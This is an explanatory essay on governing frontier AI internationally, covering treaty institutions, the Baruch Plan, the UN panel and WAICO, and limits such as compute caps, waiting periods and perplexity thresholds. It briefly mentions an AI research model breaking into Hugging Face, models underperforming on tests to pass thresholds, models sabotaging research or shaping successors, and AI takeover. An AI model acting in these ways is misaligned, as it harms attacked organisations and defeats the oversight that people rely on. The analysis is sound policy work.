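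### Adapting to AI instead of restricting it

Resilience is also central to the view that society should adapt to advanced AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of this view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

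Narayanan and Kapoor separate the stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations decide whether to use the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A better model can arrive in a few months, but a hospital that wants to use it may still have to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

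If they are right, the leader gains much less than the argument for joint rules supposes. A six-month lead in models is worth little to a country that needs ten years to put them to good use. In a related argument, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) describes the competition as a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. In some scenarios, a country that reaches advanced AI after its rival could later pull ahead because it copes better with these problems.

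Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt part of the shared risk. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and they believe people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. They present their account as the median outcome, not a certainty, and argue that policy should aim to reduce uncertainty. They worry that if AI does turn out to be a normal technology, steps meant to control a superintelligence will make AI's ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse.

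By November 2026, the position had moved closer to its opponents' view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to continue improving quickly and say they take the automation of AI research seriously. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. But they think AI companies and many of the companies' harshest critics wrongly assume that capability decides everything. The companies therefore promise that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, while the critics conclude that slowing it down is the main way to stay safe.

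Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning models and restricting access to them cannot be enough. A hospital or power company that can withstand an attack and recover quickly is safer whichever model the attacker used.

The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this argument. According to Roytburg, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff when they tried to use the models to defend the company. They used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has an interest in making this point because his business depends on open models, but the case shows how a restriction meant to stop attackers can also hinder the people they attack.

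The same incident shows a weakness in the argument about slow institutions. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face without anyone there having to adopt it. Slow adoption delays most of the benefits of AI because they depend on permission, training or trust, but an attacker needs none of these. So the harms could arrive much faster than the benefits, and faster than institutions can prepare for them.

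Resilience also depends on being able to recover, so backup systems would not help against the unrecoverable first failure that supporters of a treaty fear. The two camps disagree mainly about whether such a failure is plausible. Someone who thinks every plausible AI disaster would leave most institutions standing should spend heavily on resilience, but anyone who sees even a small chance of an unrecoverable one has a reason to slow down too.

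Much depends on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of this use tasks with easily checked answers. AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, and they see "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is useful evidence that those agents could not replace researchers, but it does not rule out AI greatly accelerating research, because AI that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster even if it cannot produce a good paper by itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

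### The cost of delay

Opponents of joint limits also point to the people more advanced AI might help. Some heads of AI companies predict a century of progress within a few years. If medicine advanced even a fraction as fast, a year's delay would mean that some people died of diseases that could otherwise have been cured in time.

A rough calculation shows how much the harm from delay depends on what one expects AI to achieve. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that a one-year delay in AI postponed a complete cure for cancer by a year. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would instead have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

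The argument is therefore stronger against a long halt than a short one. If a treaty removed the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider enough to justify one, the cancer deaths that AI could have prevented would take about 80 years to outweigh the benefit. If AI could have prevented deaths from all causes, this would take about 14 years. Both figures leave out future generations, who matter a great deal to many supporters of a halt, and assume that the cures would have arrived immediately.

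Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to doubt that last assumption. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years, because regulators need evidence and new treatments can be dangerous. A one-year delay in frontier AI might therefore postpone many cures by much less than a year. They would rather ask what prevents faster testing, including testing by computer simulation, and how to reform the agencies that approve medicines. Governments could start on these questions now, with the models they already have, whether or not they agreed to limit the next ones.

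## The case for putting decisions in a shared international institution

Most of the plans above leave the largest decisions to the United States, China and a few companies. Some people think that decisions affecting everyone should not rest with so few actors, and want an international institution to make at least some of them.

Supporters of a shared institution argue that an AI system that escapes human control could harm people in every country, but most of them have no vote in American elections and no say in what a company trains. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, point out that a few people in a handful of companies are making choices for everyone, including whether to build AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. Governments also have a practical reason to share these decisions, since they cannot protect their citizens from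 a system trained abroad, however strict their own laws are.

Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that power used to shift among countries but that governments are now losing it to "a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Elders, a group of former presidents and other senior statespeople, want the UN General Assembly to have its legal experts draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency.

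These are good reasons for wanting a wider say, but they don't show that a shared institution would work. It might be too slow, or the two countries that matter most might ignore it. How serious those problems are depends on what the institution is supposed to do.

### Six possible jobs

Proposals for a "global AI agency" often combine jobs that existing institutions keep apart:

| Function | Question it answers | Usual model |
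|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | What does the evidence support? | The UN climate panel |
| Standard-setting | What counts as safe practice? | The civil aviation agency |
| Inspection | Is everyone keeping the rules? | The atomic energy agency |
| Licensing | May this project go ahead? | National regulators |
| Joint development | What should countries build together? | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
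| Benefit-sharing | Who gets access, and on what terms? | Intelsat, the satellite organisation |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research for 195 governments without telling them what to do, so countries with opposed policies can accept its findings. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, think an AI panel should copy this neutrality but work faster. Each round of climate reports takes six to seven years because experts and governments review every draft. On that schedule, an AI assessment that began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would come out in 2029 or 2030. An AI panel would also need companies to let it see their latest models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

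The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for flying and audits how governments apply them. It does not audit airlines, but its members are supposed to keep an airline that breaks the rules out of their airspace. That sanction is effective because an airline cannot serve a country without landing there. An AI model is harder to keep out because it can serve foreign customers over the internet, and border controls cannot stop a model whose weights are already public.

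Klein and Patrick also object that AI resembles electricity more than aviation and has too many uses for one set of standards. They would rather have existing agencies write rules for their own fields, as the World Health Organization has begun to do for medicine. This could work well for a hospital's use of AI, but it would not cover a research model inside a developer's data centre, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

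The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each type of nuclear equipment or material under export control has between 6 and 59.

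The nuclear comparison becomes much weaker once a model exists, because stolen plutonium can make only a limited number of bombs, while a thief can make as many copies of a stolen model as there are chips to run them. Belfield also concedes that the scheme would be less useful if better methods let developers use fewer chips.

The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Klein and Patrick attribute much of the nuclear regime's success to the superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons. Countries that wanted nuclear power had to accept strict conditions because they had no other supplier. Today, a country that dislikes Western conditions on AI could turn to China. Even the IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested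 a bomb in 2006.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose international controls on AI projects that vary with risk, although no world body licenses individual industrial projects. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Officials would have to assign each project to a category before it was built, and they could easily choose the wrong one.

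The model for a shared international AI laboratory is CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. AI companies, however, already have the money, the machines and most of the staff, so governments would have to give them a reason to join or force them to. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Both rules would suit research on making AI safe, but publishing every advance in capability would help anyone who wanted to build dangerous systems outside the laboratory.

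Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent for sharing a technology that one country dominates. In 1964 the United States invited other countries to co-own a global satellite network, with votes in proportion to their shares. The American company Comsat started with 61% of the votes but still needed some partners to agree to important decisions. By July 1969 the network covered the whole world. A later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%.

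The United States had an obvious reason to share, because a telephone network becomes more valuable as more countries connect to it. The leader in AI may instead think a powerful model is worth most when nobody else has one. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist safely, but two competing superintelligence projects would still be in the race that a shared institution was meant to prevent.

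### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously discussed giving an international body direct control of a dangerous technology. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and by the middle of that year it had about nine.

An American committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, concluded that inspections alone would fail because too many peaceful plants could also make material for bombs, and inspectors would always lag behind the plants' operators. They proposed that an international authority carry out the dangerous work itself, from mining uranium to running the most sensitive plants. Any country that did such work on its own would then be breaking the rules,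 whatever its stated purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative, presented an amended version on June 14. The authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license and inspect the others, do its own research and promote peaceful uses. Once the system was working and had penalties for violations, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give its technical knowledge to the authority.

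Baruch had added a condition that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Acheson thought this would antagonise the Soviet Union for little benefit, since the only real response to a major violation would be war, which a veto would not prevent. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto because the United States and its friends had a majority in the UN and could outvote it on everything else.

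The order of the steps caused just as much trouble. Under the American plan, foreign officials would have surveyed Soviet territory for uranium while the United States still had its bombs, and the plan set no dates for giving them up. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union's Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, whether that was the American monopoly on the bomb or Soviet secrecy.

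The commission approved the American approach on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a better offer. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever Baruch proposed. If so, concessions on vetoes or timing would not have saved the plan, which needed Soviet agreement.

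The comparison with AI is partly encouraging. The United States leads China by months and has no monopoly, so an agreement could have both countries stop at the same moment. Plan A does this by raising a single limit for both at the same rate. But in 1946 governments controlled the technology, and everyone had seen what it could do to a city. An AI agreement would also have to bind private companies, while people still disagreed about whether the danger was real.

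### What exists in December 2026

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve as individuals. In its preliminary report, presented in July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (Xinhua, 2026). The panel can assess evidence and publish its conclusions, but it cannot stop a project that worries it or make companies hand over evidence.

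The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners can all take part. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. But the dialogue cannot make rules. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) wrote in August that neither UN process could produce binding law and that nobody there was discussing a treaty.

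Guterres called on November 23 for a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework" with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that the UN held with the government of Barbados. He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's news service described his proposal more cautiously, as a call to "begin discussions".

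The next day he told the Security Council that the panel and the dialogue should be used to build this cooperation, including common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He can propose such a framework, but only states can adopt it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue it for almost all of that year.

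China has meanwhile created its own institution. On July 16, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. They include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, but not the United States. By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. China was the first to do so, on November 6, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

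*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation for the benefit of all humanity. According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, WAICO may coordinate national strategies and technical standards, help members build up their AI industries, match suppliers with customers and encourage open-source development. It deals only with civilian AI, and its listed functions do not include inspecting data centres, licensing models or halting a project. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still eventually issue binding principles, which the UN would then find hard to ignore.

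For now, WAICO is mainly an organisation for spreading AI, though it also has a general aim of addressing AI's risks. Its focus on spreading AI makes it attractive to countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, but it would need very different powers to control superintelligence.

### One convention or many bodies?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would replace this patchwork with a *framework convention*, a treaty in which countries agree on general aims and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols with specific obligations. The convention would cover AI's benefits, its global risks and how humanity decides about its future. An early protocol would deal with public safety and could start with a core group of countries before extending to all.

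The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. A 1985 convention set no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later, and every country eventually joined. Climate change is the discouraging precedent. After a framework convention in 1992, countries took five years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol and just over seven more to bring it into force, and the United States never ratified it. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, but fossil fuels were much harder to replace. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels, since developers have no safer product that would earn them as much.

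The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. Almost two years later, Magliveras found that fewer than half the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

Klein and Patrick think a single structure is unrealistic and expect a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. Each could have the members it needed, and some could begin without a treaty. Their best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty, but banks avoid countries it blacklists, and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. A similar group of democracies could rate countries on AI safety and discourage companies from working in those with lax rules.

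Klein and Patrick also warned in 2024 that a dissatisfied country can turn to another body or found a new one. WAICO has since become another body that countries can turn to.

The better arrangement depends on the task. Overlapping bodies can share scientific evidence or write standards for hospitals, because a gap in one place leaves the rest of the work intact. But a single permissive country could be enough to defeat a limit on superintelligence. A sensible combination would be a strict protocol for the few most dangerous projects, with existing agencies handling ordinary uses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave room for this by suggesting that their protocol build on existing bodies where possible.

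### Who gets a vote

Voting rules can decide an outcome before anyone has discussed the substance. In November 2026, countries met in Geneva to review a treaty on inhumane weapons, and they had to decide by consensus. A clear majority supported negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that American diplomats also helped weaken the text. After a night of concessions, the countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold supports a treaty, but the change in wording is clear. A majority vote would have started negotiations on a binding protocol, though perhaps without the countries whose weapons mattered most.

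A consensus rule favours countries that are content with what happens when there is no agreement. One country can keep a project going if the institution needs consensus to forbid it, or stop a project if the institution needs consensus to permit it. For superintelligence, the choice between these two rules may matter more than the number of seats on the council.

If each country had one vote, the 129 least populous of the UN's 193 members could form a two-thirds majority with only about 8% of the world's people. Large countries are unlikely to let such a majority decide something they consider vital. Intelsat weighted votes by investment instead, but doing the same for AI would return most of the power to the countries that already have it.

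If members of the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision then binds all members. A similar rule for AI could require majorities both of the countries that host frontier developers and of those that don't, so that neither group could impose its wishes on the other.

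WAICO also seeks consensus first. If that fails, it allows decisions by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members ratified and everyone present voted, as few as 18 could decide for all of them. If WAICO had only three members, two could decide, and Magliveras fears that it would then become a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

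Treaties to control superintelligence can also differ in how they share power. In Plan S, the Executive Council starts with two members. *Article III* of another draft treaty would have a conference of all the parties set overall policy and elect the council. This would give smaller countries some control over the body that runs the treaty from day to day, though a country with frontier developers might not join without a guaranteed seat.

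### What smaller states could gain and offer

At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a frontier developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank there. She also wants a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and would make it a condition of buying them. The switch would stop a model from serving customers in Barbados, but not an agent attacking the island from a server elsewhere.

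Smaller countries could also gain better evidence. The UN panel reported in November that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would let countries test models themselves. China is offering 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

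In return, these countries can offer their markets, their data and, in a few cases, things AI companies cannot easily do without. The Netherlands, for example, has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. President Macron of France told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety, before selling in a market. A small country that set this condition alone would risk losing the service, but refusing a large group could cost companies substantial revenue.

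Klein and Patrick suggest another bargain, modeled on an agreement that requires users of a country's genetic resources to share the benefits. Developers who want data from poorer countries to improve their models could owe something to the people who supply it. This would give those countries income from AI, but it might also give them a reason to want larger models sooner.

### What the public wants

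Most people don't seem to want either superpower to decide for them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, itself a shared institution, close to the 55% who trusted their own country. This suggests that many people would accept rules from a body above their national government. It doesn't show that they would trust a new world agency, which would have no track record.

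Americans are also wary of superhuman AI, which the companies are trying to build. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. However, support for a limit might fall if people expected it to delay medical treatments or help China.

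Citizens' assemblies aim for more considered answers by giving ordinary people time to hear experts and debate with one another. During the Bletchley summit of 2023, a People's Panel of 11 British members of the public followed a week of public events on AI. They recommended a global governing body in which citizens would sit alongside governments, companies and academics. Eleven people from one country cannot represent the world, but their proposal would give citizens a direct role, whereas nearly all the institutions above would represent people only through their governments. A permanent assembly of people chosen by lot from every region could question an AI agency's decisions and publish its objections, even if governments kept the final vote.

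### The danger of a single centre of power

An institution strong enough to stop a superintelligence project would be dangerous if a government, a group of officials or a misaligned AI gained control of it. The risk is greatest if the institution both holds the most capable AI and decides who else may build it, because whoever controlled it would then face no rival of comparable strength. Several competing developers at least limit one another, though they also race each other.

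In 1946, Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers proposed spreading an international atomic authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that a government seizing those on its own soil would gain no decisive advantage and other countries would have time to respond. Spreading data centres would help in the same way if an AI needed huge numbers of chips to be dangerous, but each site that held a copy of the model would be another place where it could be stolen.

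Cass-Beggs and colleagues would divide the work among a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. The people who built an AI would then not be the ones who judged its safety. This separation would mean little if the same few governments chose the heads of all five bodies.

Belfield's agency would be limited to certifying national regulators and would not build frontier AI itself. Belfield also proposes a joint project to build it, led by the United States with its allies and companies, and argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single states. Chinese rivals might see little difference between an allied project and an American one. A global laboratory would have a better claim to represent everyone, but fewer outsiders would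 be able to resist it.

Voting rules could offer some protection too. An institution could require broad agreement before it built a more powerful system, but let a smaller group of countries order a temporary stop. Anyone who captured the majority would find it easier to halt AI than to expand it. Countries could abuse this power to block a competitor's harmless project, so a stop would need to expire unless an independent tribunal or a larger majority renewed it.

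Members could also keep the right to leave, as WAICO's members can after giving a year's notice. This right protects them against domination by the host country, and it does no harm in a body that limits nobody's AI. But if a treaty restrained superintelligence, a year might be long enough for a departing country to train the system that the treaty forbade. Banning withdrawal would avoid relying on that notice period, but it would bind members to the institution even if it went wrong.

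## What an agreed limit would measure, and how much it would slow AI

Nobody can measure the danger of AI directly, so proposed agreements to pace AI development, whether among companies or states, limit things that are easier to measure and should rise with the danger. Each measure misses some ways of making progress, and a developer that only wants to satisfy the rule will look for those ways.

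| Limit | What a developer may not do | Main supporters | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Train a model with more than a set number of calculations | Scher and colleagues, in Plan S | Get more out of the same compute |
| Share of compute for capability research | Spend more than a set percentage of its compute on making models more capable | AI Futures Project | Label the research as something else, or outsource it |
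| Waiting period | Use a new model for AI research before a fixed time has passed | Amodei, AI Futures Project | Use a model that falls just outside the rule |
| Capability threshold with a safety case | Pass a tested level of ability without showing that it is safe to do so | Amodei | Win over the assessors, or have the model underperform on the test |
| Perplexity | Train a model that predicts text better than a set level | OpenAI | Improve the model after this first stage of training |

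### Total training compute

A limit on total training compute is the easiest to apply, because a developer can work out how much compute a run will use before it begins. The total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 calculations. That is below the European Union's threshold for the largest models but six times the most that Plan S would normally allow.

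A limit on training compute slows the growth of the largest models, which used to be much the same as slowing AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China still largely equated the two, while companies were already turning to other ways to improve their models. One is to let a model reason at length before it answers, which uses more compute for each question but adds nothing to the training total.

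Better training methods also weaken the limit, so Plan S restricts research too. Few other supporters of pacing want to restrict research.

### The share of compute spent on capability research

As the AI Futures Project uses the term, a compute cap lets a company keep all its chips but limits how many it may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the split for an independent auditor to check. Capability research would include training models, experimenting with better methods, preparing training data, and running any AI agents that help with these. It would also include work that makes a model both safer and more capable.

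In the sample disclosure, which uses illustrative figures rather than a real company's, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, such as work on safety. If capability research were capped at about 20%, the same company could give 51% to customers and 11% to other research. It would have far more compute to sell, which should make a cap easier for investors to accept than a halt.

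In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version, in which companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions, so that nobody had to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. A company that counted capability research as safety work would be paying for research its competitors could use. But companies might keep their newest methods out of the safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start with a much lower minimum for safety research, perhaps 5%, and raise it once the rules worked.

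Companies could get around a cap by having an outside firm use their models to generate training data, or by training on conversations with customers. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Deciding which jobs count as capability research is harder, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition of it.

It also matters whether the compute for safety research comes from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If a catastrophe was 75% likely at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduced the chance to 51%. If it was 25% likely, the chance fell to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowered the chance by no more than one further percentage point. In this model, most of the benefit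 comes from doing more safety research and very little from slowing down. But the model assumes that more compute for safety research reliably makes AI safer, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to do the research that superintelligence would require.

#### A rough calculation of the lost speed

Cutting a company's research compute by three-quarters would slow its research by less than a factor of four, because many experiments add little to what the others have already found. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed. The calculation below applies that estimate to a 15% cap, using simple arithmetic separate from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

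If speed rises with compute to the power *a*, then 3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* is about 0.51 and speed rises roughly as the square root of compute. Cutting research compute from 64% of the total to 15% leaves 15/64 of it, or about 0.23. Since (15/64)^0.51 is about 0.48, the company would keep about half its speed.

This calculation ignores several factors that could change the result a lot. A company's total compute keeps growing, and if it doubled every year, 15% of the total would equal the original 64% after about two years. The exponent may also be wrong for the period that matters most, when AI agents do most of the research. Compute would then run the researchers as well as their experiments, so losing it could slow research more. A company that started with less than 64% of its compute in capability research would slow down less.

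### Waiting periods

Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. During the wait, a company could still test and sell its new model but would have to do its research with older ones. The wait would slow AI most when it is improving quickly, because researchers lose more by using an older model when each generation is much better than the last.

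The AI Futures Project, which in August suggested a lag of about nine months, sees this as a political advantage. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can readily accept a waiting period, since they would expect it to hardly slow anything. The rule would also delay the point at which a company's models were capable enough to sabotage its research or shape their successors to share their aims. Customers would often have a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, so the public would get some warning of what it could do.

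Compute caps, by contrast, have most of their effect at the start. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post from the AI Futures Project, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. They also discuss a *freeze*, which would bar any model above a fixed capability level from doing AI research.

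annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out how a waiting period might run from day to day:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies those exact internal numbers.
2. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. Training can continue.
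3. The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named version early, for example to stop a harmful model that is already causing damage.

The third step stops developers from avoiding the wait by making a long series of small improvements, as they could if they compared each version only with the one before. Someone still has to decide what "substantially" means. Training continues because banning it would encourage developers to save fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would accumulate in the meantime and make the next model a bigger jump.

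Besides adopting its 14-day waiting period, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its internal numbers, or weights. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

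One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Either way, the pause affects only one stage of development, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

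### The estimated delays

The AI Futures Project has put several of these measures through its computer model of AI progress:

| Measure | Assumption | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year, to the "intelligence explosion" |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
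| 14-day waiting period | Stays in force while AI progress speeds up | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities |

The first estimate comes from Larsen and Dean, who mean by "intelligence explosion" a period of very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI. The others come from Lifland. All of them are outputs of a model, and nobody can yet test its most important assumptions, such as how much AI researchers will speed up AI research. Lifland stresses that the figures for the 60-to-90-day wait are midpoints of wide ranges, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of Anthropic's training delay.

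Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model through to superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is small because research continues with the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. These figures are consistent with Lifland's but are hardly independent support, since a mistake in the shared model would affect both.

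The estimates also don't show that caps work better than waiting periods, because the table compares a severe cap (15%) with a mild waiting period (60 days). The year's delay from the cap is at least plausible. Halving the speed of research would make a year's work take two years, so a cap would delay the explosion by about a year if it would otherwise have been a year away. Someone who expects AI to speed up research only modestly should expect waiting periods to have even less effect than Lifland calculates.

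The largest of these delays would barely reach the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing, and his own waiting period would fall well short of it. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

### Perplexity

OpenAI would rather limit the models themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed on November 22 that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to help set common limits. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. To measure its perplexity, the developer gives it text it was not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each actual next token. The *loss* is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of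 the loss, so better predictions lower both.

OpenAI measures this on some of its own private code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%, and perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The later model was then about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

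Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of what the model has already learned. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many tests became obsolete, and that better scores have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

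A limit on loss also has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute. A developer that finds a better pretraining method can reach a lower loss with the same compute, so a limit on loss would still restrain it when a limit on compute would not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

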